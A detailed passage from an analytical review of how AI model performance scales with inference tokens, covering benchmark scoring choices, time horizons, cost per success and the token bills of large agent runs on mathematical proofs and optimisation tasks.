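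### Credit for the best answer so far

McFadyen and colleagues took the scores for every budget from the same long attempts and did not run separate attempts at each budget. Let s be the best score that an attempt ever reaches and κ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. At a budget of t tokens, the attempt counts as

S(t) = 0 if t < κ, and S(t) = s if t ≥ κ

The curve is the average of S(t) over all attempts. It shows cumulative success, so it can't fall. An attempt still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one.

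This scoring can hide a large fall in accuracy. The earlier hypothetical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 85% over twenty rounds of reasoning, but its cumulative score would rise to 99.9%, because right answers would still count after the model changed them to wrong ones. Such a curve therefore could not show the falls in accuracy that Gema and colleagues found with longer reasoning.

The scoring is fair when the model learns whether each submission is correct, because the attempt stops at the first correct one. A user would get the same result on work that can be checked reliably, such as a formal proof. Without that feedback, the score measures a form of coverage, because the user would still have to work out which submission to trust.

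McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this mattered by taking the attempts made without feedback and rescoring them by their first or last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, using a model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

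### Answering again, with and without feedback

When published tests of the five main benchmarks state a limit on submissions, they allow one per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from allowing more. This table shows the increase in points from the first submission to the best result after any number of submissions. To make the benchmarks comparable, McFadyen and colleagues counted a HealthBench answer as solved if it scored above 0.38, the median for all attempts.

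| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Models have no tools on the exam, so the only new information they get is that an answer is wrong. They needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain, compared with three on FrontierMath. Much of the exam's curve therefore shows the effect of letting a model keep answering until it is told to stop, which isn't possible for an open question because the person asking doesn't know the answer.

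On Terminal-Bench, the official verdict added little to agents' eventual success, possibly because they can run commands and see the results. But agents needed fewer submissions when they received the verdict, reaching 90% of the gain by the fifth submission instead of the 14th.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) also found that feedback matters, in a much smaller test of Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 20,000 tokens per task, loops in which the model revised its code after feedback solved at least 97.8% of the tasks on average, while longer reasoning and independent attempts both levelled off well below 100%. A loop needs enough budget for several rounds before it helps, and with only 1,000 tokens, independent attempts did best, solving 80% of the tasks against 58% for a single agent revising its own work.

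### What a plateau means here

Most attempts ended long before the budget ran out. A judge model stopped an attempt when three submissions in a row meant the same thing. Without feedback, this rule ended 94% of the attempts on FrontierMath, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and all of them on HealthBench. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a large share of attempts (34%) used up the budget.

An attempt that has ended can't raise the curve, so the curve may flatten at the right only because few attempts were still running. But the judge stopped models that had run out of new answers, and more tokens alone would probably not have helped many of them, though a different scaffold might have.

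McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if the last doubling of the token budget added less than 0.3 points, equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. By this rule, scores were still rising at the budget limit for all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the cyber tasks. On HealthBench, all six models were flat within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while most of the later ones kept improving up to larger budgets.

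The number of extra successes needed to count as continued growth under the rule depends on the number of attempts. Five attempts at each of FrontierMath's 12 problems make 60 attempts, so one extra success adds 1.7 percentage points, which is enough. The 71 cyber tasks give 355 attempts, and two extra successes are enough. A curve described as "still rising" may therefore be rising very slowly.

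On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the oldest and newest models in the group, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability. AISI's April chart had also included Sonnet 4.5, with a caption saying that models kept making progress across the budgets tested.

Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score, short of the maximum. One more step in any of its five runs would have added 0.6 points, so the flat curve between 50 million and 100 million tokens means that no run completed another step. But some runs may have had no steps left to complete. This was a newer version of the model than the one AISI tested in April, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the whole range in six of ten attempts.

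The original study's finding of no plateau may still hold for the models it tested, but the plateau shows that the finding couldn't be safely extended to the next model. In May, AISI still thought performance on its ranges would probably improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

### What newer models do with the tokens

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between older and newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to do so. They estimated how each part changed with a model's release date for tasks of average difficulty.

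This analysis covered six benchmarks and left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a task was within reach rose on all six. The increase was 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the cyber tasks and 25 on Terminal-Bench, but less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the cyber tasks they could solve, and about two thirds as many on Terminal-Bench. Token use showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

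Ord regards it as a lesser kind of progress when a model only needs fewer tokens to reach the same score. These results are encouraging by that standard, because newer models solved tasks that older ones could not solve consistently at any budget tested. The results also support METR's suspicion that newer models gain most at high spending. On the cyber tasks, newer models had steeper curves, and the ranking by slope almost exactly matched the order of release.

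Newer models have outperformed the six in the study, which averaged 66% on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. GPT-5.6-sol reached 85% in tests by Sun and colleagues. On the six longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite, Mythos Preview succeeded every time with only 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. These models have almost no room to improve on the same tasks, so the slopes measured in early 2026 are weak evidence of how they would respond to larger budgets on harder tasks.

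### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether a fixed token budget solves more tasks when it is spent on one long attempt or split equally among ten shorter ones. The table gives the average share of tasks solved at the largest budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The last column shows the total budget at which ten attempts begin to solve more tasks than one.

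| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On tasks with tools, a short attempt often runs out of tokens before making much progress, so splitting the budget across several attempts helps only when the total is large. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. A forecast of a model's score at 10 million tokens therefore needs to specify how those tokens are divided among attempts.

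The HealthBench result is doubtful. The cut-off is the median score, so about half of single attempts count as successes by design. The grading is also noisy. The differences between the judge's scores and the consensus of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that this noise cancels out because the errors go both ways, which is true of an average score but not of the chance that at least one of ten scores passes a cut-off.

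Suppose a model gives an answer worth 0.30 every time. With normally distributed errors of that size, one grading passes the 0.38 cut-off 37% of the time, and at least one of ten independent gradings passes it 99% of the time. The real errors tend to repeat on the same questions, so the inflation is smaller, but some of the 28-point gain probably comes from the judge's errors. The gain from resubmission on HealthBench has the same problem. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is real, because the judge there accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

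### How the curves compare with training laws

AISI's series does fairly well on the measured quantity, because McFadyen and colleagues scored six models on the same tasks with the same rules and scaffold, which few other comparisons of inference compute have done. Tokens are a poor common unit, though, because runs at the same point on the horizontal axis can differ widely in cost. AISI's July comparison put a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

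The experiments do not meet the requirement for a stated formula. AISI says success on its cyber tasks grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, but it publishes no constants and no comparison with an S-curve or a curve with a ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues report slopes and plateaus without fitting a formula to the whole curve. The tested budget was 625 times the usual one on HealthBench and 78 times on Humanity's Last Exam, but the log-linear claim for the cyber ranges covers only a tenfold increase in tokens.

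Nobody registered a forecast for a larger token budget and then tested it. AISI lists predicting large-budget results from small-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it. Two other papers show why such predictions are hard.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of AI agents' best score so far on research tasks. Given the first 5–20% of a single run, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay the same. The best score stays flat for long stretches and then jumps suddenly, and the language models used as forecasters predicted gains that never came. Looking at several runs of each task together did help to rank tasks by how much room for improvement remained. That ranking would help an evaluator decide where to use more compute, but it is far from a prediction of the score.

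*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that the number of attempts per task limits what anyone can infer about further attempts, however many tasks there are. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each task and solves half of them. It might have a 50% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others. A second attempt would raise the share of tasks solved at least once to 75% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second. Five attempts per task narrow the possibilities but still leave more than one, so any forecast for fifty attempts depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks.

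Irregular provides some independent replication. It used its own tasks and measured budgets in turns, and it also found that newer models kept improving at larger budgets. Without published constants, nobody can check whether the two curves agree beyond their general direction.

AISI suggests that more compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming and mathematics. HealthBench fits this explanation, since the models had no way to test their advice. The other benchmarks fit less well. The models had no tools or feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, but their cumulative scores still rose by 8.3 points beyond the usual budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling the usual maximum budget added only 0.3 points, even though the models could run the code they were repairing.

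## Long software tasks: tokens, human time and time horizons

A benchmark's curve can flatten just because the benchmark has run out of longer tasks. In July 2026 AISI suggested a way to predict how many tokens a task needs from the time it would take a skilled person. If the relation were the same for all tasks and models, forecasters could estimate the token budget for a month-long project without running one.

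### Tokens against human time

AISI combined 211 software tasks from METR with 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it found the successful run that used the fewest tokens and plotted that token count against the time the task takes a person. The software runs came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber runs from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Longer tasks took more tokens in both groups, though with a lot of scatter. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

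Using the successful run with the fewest tokens leaves out much of the waste from wrong turns, so the trend should mostly show the work that a task requires. But the method has biases in both directions. The lowest token count is probably close to the true minimum for short tasks, which many models solve, and further above it for long tasks, which few models solve. This makes the trend too steep. Token limits have the opposite effect, because they exclude long tasks that an agent could have solved only by using a very large number of tokens.

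AISI's own illustration doesn't fit its exponent. AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. If token use rises from a thousand to a million while human time rises 60-fold, the exponent is 1.7. Even a rise from 9,000 to 1 million would imply an exponent of 1.15.

The exponent agrees more closely with the illustration if it applies to tokens rather than to human time, so that human time grows as a power of tokens. Tokens would then grow as human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.43. The table compares these possibilities, assuming a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens.

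| | One minute | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.7 on human time | 5,000 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| Exponent of 1.0 | 5,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| Exponent of 1.43 on human time (0.7 on tokens) | 5,000 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's illustration | thousands | millions | billions |

The steepest version comes closest to the illustration but still falls short of billions of tokens for a week-long task. AISI doesn't state which variable the exponent applies to, and says the detailed work is forthcoming. Until it publishes that work, estimates for a week-long task can differ by a factor of almost 300.

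Token use could grow more than proportionally because agents reread their record at every call. Ten times as many calls would then take about 100 times as many tokens, at least until the agent starts to condense the record.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, may explain how these differences between tasks produce a smooth overall curve. It found that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on each task therefore follows its own S-curve as the token budget grows, and a larger budget raises the average mainly by letting the model solve tasks that need more tokens. The abstract doesn't mention human time.

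Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that take humans between one minute and 100 hours, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a model solves a task whenever its budget allows at least 5,000 tokens per minute of human time. Its score rises by about 26 points with each tenfold increase in the token budget per task and reaches 100% at 30 million tokens. Plotted against the logarithm of the budget, the score forms a straight line entirely because of the task lengths the designers chose. If most of the tasks were short, the same model's curve would flatten early.

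Jorgensen and colleagues also looked for ways to evaluate models with less compute. Their full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, but 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens each were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Predicting models' scores is harder than ranking them, and they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

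### Horizons at two budgets

A model's time horizon also depends on its token budget. AISI measures cyber horizons at an 80% success rate, and its estimated horizon at the current frontier rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget is raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The horizon is seven times as long with 20 times the tokens, so it grows as the budget to the power of 0.65. If that trend held, a horizon ten times as long would need about 35 times the tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range, and by the same calculation it would need 47 times the tokens for a tenfold increase.

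The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it lies beyond most of the data. When AISI described its cyber suite in May, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI wrote that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that horizons became impossible to calculate. The July estimates use a penalised fit, which can give a finite estimate when an ordinary fit would not, but the estimate depends partly on the penalty. METR (2026) had a similar problem in March, when correcting a mistake in its own penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

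The token budget also changes the measured pace of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI had estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months, so they would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

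If horizons at the two budgets grow at different rates, the increase in tokens needed to multiply the horizon by a given factor changes over time. With these growth rates and a sevenfold gap today, the gap a year earlier would have been only about 2.4-fold. Ten times the horizon would then have required more than 2,000 times the tokens, compared with 35 times now. This calculation is rough because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% comparison, but it shows why an exponent measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next.

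Ruiloba Portilla also found that newer models could make use of larger token budgets, but saw no consistent trend in how much they gained per token. AISI's runs are better evidence on this point because they vary the budget for each model.

### METR's horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, but they mostly don't account for the token budget. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates 50% and 80% horizons from over a hundred software tasks. METR gives each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off, so the horizons measure what the model can do near its plateau, regardless of how many tokens it needs to get there.

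Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The same uncertainty affects any law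 that relates tokens to human time. If every human time were wrong by the same factor, the exponent would not change, but it would if that factor grew with task length.

Horizons on benchmarks may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published for their own research tasks. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The comparison converts another capability index into METR horizons, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Still, such a large gap suggests that tokens per human hour on benchmark tasks are a poor guide to messier work.

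### Larger tasks or more compute per task

Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only when a model's cost rises relative to what a person would cost for the same task, not when it rises because the tasks are larger. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the price, its cost relative to a person hasn't changed, and developers can repeat that kind of progress without making AI labour uncompetitive.

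In AISI's figures, the time horizon is 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That is 1.25 million tokens per hour of the horizon at the smaller budget and 3.6 million at the larger. The twentyfold increase in budget therefore combines a sevenfold increase in task length with an almost threefold increase in tokens per human hour. These budgets are upper limits, and a typical successful run uses fewer tokens.

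Redwood guesses that on easily checked work, once a model nears the limit of its ability, there may be a wide range in which each doubling of the time horizon takes eight times the compute. Ten times the horizon would then take 1,000 times the compute. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from new models completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. It thinks some advances, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost.

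### Ord's case that spending drove the gains

Ord was more pessimistic in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). Over the seven years of METR's trend, models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset part of this, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of the best results had still grown exponentially.

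To test this, Ord used a METR chart of 50% horizons against spending per task. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives a cost per human hour. Each model has a "sweet spot" where this cost is lowest. Ord also defined a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At their sweet spots, models cost between 40 cents (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3) per human hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Costs were far higher near their plateaus, reaching $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in inference spending had driven part of METR's trend, and concluded that real applications would lag increasingly far behind the trend.

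The chart also shows the returns to spending more on a single model. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long needed a budget 25 times as large, which is a slightly worse return than Redwood's guess of eight times the compute for twice the horizon. METR had estimated GPT-5's costs from o1's prices, but an error in the price per token wouldn't change their ratio, because it would change both figures by the same factor. The table compares the rates.

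| Source of the rate | Increase in compute for ten times the length |
|---|---|
| AISI's cheapest runs, exponent on human time | 5 to 10 times |
| AISI's cheapest runs, exponent on tokens | 10 to 27 times |
| AISI's horizons at the current frontier | 35 times |
| AISI's horizons for one recent model | 47 times |
| Redwood's guess for a model past its efficient range | 1,000 times |
| GPT-5 on METR's chart, between 45 minutes and 2 hours | about 1,800 times |

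The low figures describe the success that used the fewest tokens among many models, while the highest comes from running one model until its performance had nearly plateaued. Applying the first rate to a model in GPT-5's position would underestimate the token budget it needs by a factor of more than 100.

### Replies to Ord

A later analysis of METR's data, which Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* links to, reached the opposite conclusion from Ord's. Current models' successful runs on tasks near their 50% horizons cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share hadn't risen as horizons grew. Horizons still doubled about every three months when a task counted as solved only if the model stayed within a fixed fraction of human cost, even one thirty-second.

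The two results differ partly because Ord used spending limits rather than actual spending. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but METR's chart shows a horizon in that range only for budgets above $10. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, and expensive successes on tasks of four hours or more pull it upward. Ord's method therefore divides the price of a four-hour task by a much shorter horizon. According to the later analysis, this overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

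Successful runs also tend to be cheaper, so 3% is probably too low for a typical task. Including failed runs raised costs noticeably for o1 and o3 but changed them little for most other models. The later analysis has better evidence on whether AI labour is becoming less affordable. But it does not overturn the diminishing returns within each model's curve, which matter more for a scaling law.

But METR drew those curves by cutting off long runs at successive levels of spending, and GPT-5 sometimes produced its answer only late in a run. The curves may therefore understate what a model could do if it were told it had only $5 to spend.

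Ord had also examined how much of the gain on exams came from longer reasoning. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against its token use and measured how far below that line the previous Claude model fell, then attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to extra tokens. Longer reasoning accounted for 28 of the 34 points gained on the hardest MATH problems, 15 of 24 on GPQA Diamond and 45 of 49 on a mock AIME. These figures come from one pair of models and assume that Anthropic built the newer one from the older.

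Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but its main reply is that the resulting costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Across tasks, Epoch estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, although small models trained on a larger model's output may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

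Epoch also doubts Ord's estimate that matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate comes mainly from the two unlabelled panels of the o1 chart, and better training methods may have steepened the curve since. But Epoch and Ord mostly disagree about the future. Falling prices can make a large token budget affordable within a few years, but they don't change how much of the original gain came from using a large budget.

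### Human and model curves

Comparing agents with people at several time budgets shows whether agents plateau because of the task or because of their own limits. *RE-Bench*, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024, did this with seven machine learning research problems and 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents levelled off even though more time still raised the experts' scores.

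METR thinks most tasks still follow this pattern, with agents ahead at low spending and people ahead at high spending, but says this could change. *EdgeBench* (2026) cites a study of long coding contests in which agents levelled off while strong human contestants kept improving. But by October 2026, some research tasks no longer followed the pattern. On four tasks in *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than human experts at lower cost at every budget observed. Costs included computing time and the experts' pay, at $119 an hour. Human scores varied widely, but *TasteVal* found no clear evidence that a larger budget would put the experts ahead.

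METR (2026) proposes measuring the point where the curves cross, which it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the largest amount x, in dollars, at which the agent's score s_A(x) is at least as high as the human's score s_H(x). METR illustrates it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If an agent achieved a 5% improvement for $10,000 and then stopped making progress, a person would need about $12,500 to match it, and that amount would be the expenditure horizon. Opus 5.5 has no such crossing point on the four *TasteVal* tasks.

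The curve also depends on whether an agent spends its time on one long run or several shorter ones. *Infrathon* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up the software that runs AI models, compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long. The best short run scored 102.6% of what the long run did on single operations, 96.9% on larger modules and 77.3% on whole systems. The results also differed by model. OpenAI's Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks in the comparison, while Claude did better with short runs on three.

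### MirrorCode

The largest token budgets in this literature come from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks, which earlier models could not do.

A billion tokens is 20 times AISI's largest budget for cyber horizons. If the horizon again grew sevenfold, it would rise from 14 hours to 98, or about two and a half working weeks. The rough match with the MirrorCode result is weak support for the trend, because the tasks are different, "weeks" is vague, and partial progress by one model is a much lower standard than 80% success. The MirrorCode agent also has a program to copy, so it can check its work against an exact reference, which most projects lack.

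AISI reported a cost of $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost about $850. Two weeks of an engineer's time would cost $9,600 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

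## Which real tasks repay millions of tokens

An agent run of a billion tokens costs $850, while two weeks of an engineer's time costs $9,600. If one run in twenty succeeded, each finished program would cost $17,000 in tokens. The agent would need to succeed in about 9% of runs to match the engineer's cost, and more often if the cost of checking its work is included.

### What a success costs

Irregular, the security company that ran cyber tests alongside AISI, proposed a simple measure for this. AISI defines cost per success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A task pays if

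value of a success > (cost of all attempts / number of successes) + cost of checking

In AISI's tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, each success costs about $33 if 30% of runs succeed and $1,000 if 1% do. Costs vary widely between tasks. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on easy tasks and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. At $100 a run, a 1% success rate means $10,000 per success.

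Checking can cost more than the tokens. If a person earns $120 an hour, Ord's rate for a software engineer, and needs half an hour to judge each attempt, checking costs $60 per attempt, including the failed ones.

| Success rate | Attempts per success | Cost of runs | Cost of checking | Total per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | $33 | $200 | $233 |
| 5% | 20 | $200 | $1,200 | $1,400 |
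| 1% | 100 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |

An automatic test that costs almost nothing to run would cut each total to a seventh.

### Why the cost first falls and then rises

With a very small token limit, almost every run stops before it can finish, so the cost of all the runs is divided among few successes. A higher limit lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Eventually, most of the runs still going have made a fatal mistake, followed a dead end or met a problem the model can't solve, so raising the limit further increases the cost per success. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise when they plotted the cost per success on their difficult tasks.

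The next table shows 100 runs of an invented task, with tokens priced at 20 cents per million. A run stops when it succeeds, and for simplicity, successes occur only at the listed limits.

| Token limit per run | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 1 | 10 | 25 | 32 | 35 |
| Total cost | $40 | $99 | $189 | $339 | $747 |
| Cost per success | $40 | $10 | $8 | $11 | $21 |
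| Cost of each extra success | $40 | $7 | $6 | $21 | $136 |

The bottom row matters most to someone deciding whether to raise the limit. If a success is worth $100, the last three successes at the 50-million-token limit lose money because they cost $136 each, even though the average success costs $21.

Several short runs may also be better than one long one. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. One long run uses as many tokens as 25 short ones, and if each short run had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But AISI's agents solved some tasks only after 10 million tokens, and those tasks may require a long run.

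AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget where the cost per success is lowest. This limit suits someone with many similar jobs. It is less suitable for estimating danger, because an attacker determined to break into one particular system would keep spending well past it.

### Mathematical proofs

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the resources used to find a major proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. The group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents working at once. If that many worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens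 on average, and a single agent at the same pace would have needed about 100 years.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems OpenAI gave them. Willison (2026) calculated that those tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. OpenAI's real cost may have been quite different, because it used a more capable internal model and the count excludes input tokens.

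The $1 million prize for solving the problem would not have covered the cost of the proof. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize and says it published the result to report on the progress of its models. Demonstrating that progress may well be worth more than $6.5 million to a company that sells AI.

The other 170 billion tokens went to the remaining open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. OpenAI reports one more result from them, on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found it in about 50 hours. Counting all the tokens, each success cost about $7.5 million at Willison's price. OpenAI moved agents off the other Millennium problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so we can't use these results to estimate a success rate for problems of that difficulty.

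The agents also had help. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. Its staff chose which versions of the problem to assign, gave the agents the Euler result, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share useful ideas between groups. Without the rumours or the guidance, a team might have needed many more tokens.

Other results cost far less. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers subjects from sphere packing to group theory. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at the price of its Sol model. Willison read the claim as less than $2,000 for each problem. On either reading, a proof cost thousands of times less than the one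 for Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI (2026) gives no token count or cost for the unit distance disproof of May 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says the model produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculations. Three hundred pages of 500 words each would be about 200,000 tokens, or $10 at GPT-6 Astra's price. If that guess is anywhere near right, the run that found one of the year's most famous results took less than a million tokens.

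These figures mostly leave out the failures. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but didn't say in its announcement how many the model failed to solve. Willison complained of the same omission for the ten results in August, and thezvi quotes Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. If OpenAI had spent as much on each of 90 failures as on each of the ten successes, the cost per success would be ten times the published figure. The total in the Navier–Stokes account is unusual because it includes the unsuccessful work.

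Published figures also leave out most of the cost of checking. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, gives a shorter, human-verified version of the proof. If each of them spent only 20 hours on it at $120 an hour, their time would have cost $21,600, about 2,000 times the guessed cost of the successful run.

A proof checker reduces the work people must do to review a proof. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it. People no longer have to follow every step, but they do need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Similarly, a checker can confirm that a program meets a written specification, but someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what users need. For widely used software, that decision serves every user, so a proof can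 be worth a large token bill.

Security research can also justify large token bills. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when its Mythos Preview model found weaknesses in cryptography. A single serious weakness can affect many systems, but this one figure doesn't show how often such a search finds anything.

### Algorithms and chip code

Optimisation is easier to study than open mathematics, because a program can score every attempt and researchers can run the same task hundreds of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, uses an evolutionary search in which later programs build on earlier ones. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares simpler approaches on 12 long tasks, including writing code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof, designing a structure and exploiting a browser flaw.

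The researchers mainly used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. On each task, they ran about 100 independent agents, as well as ten teams of ten whose members shared results on a forum. Each agent usually worked for 12 hours, and the researchers kept the best score from each set of runs. Renting chips cost about $18 per agent, or $22 on the chip-code tasks, so 100 agents cost roughly $1,800 to $2,200. The table gives the expected best score on five of the tasks.

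| Task | 10 separate agents | 100 separate agents | 10 teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a Lean proof (out of 100) | 12.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying nodes in a graph (out of 100) | 69.1 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing adverts on a grid (out of 100) | 74.5 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Attention code (runs per millisecond) | 11.21 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Decoding code (tokens per millisecond) | 1.77 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

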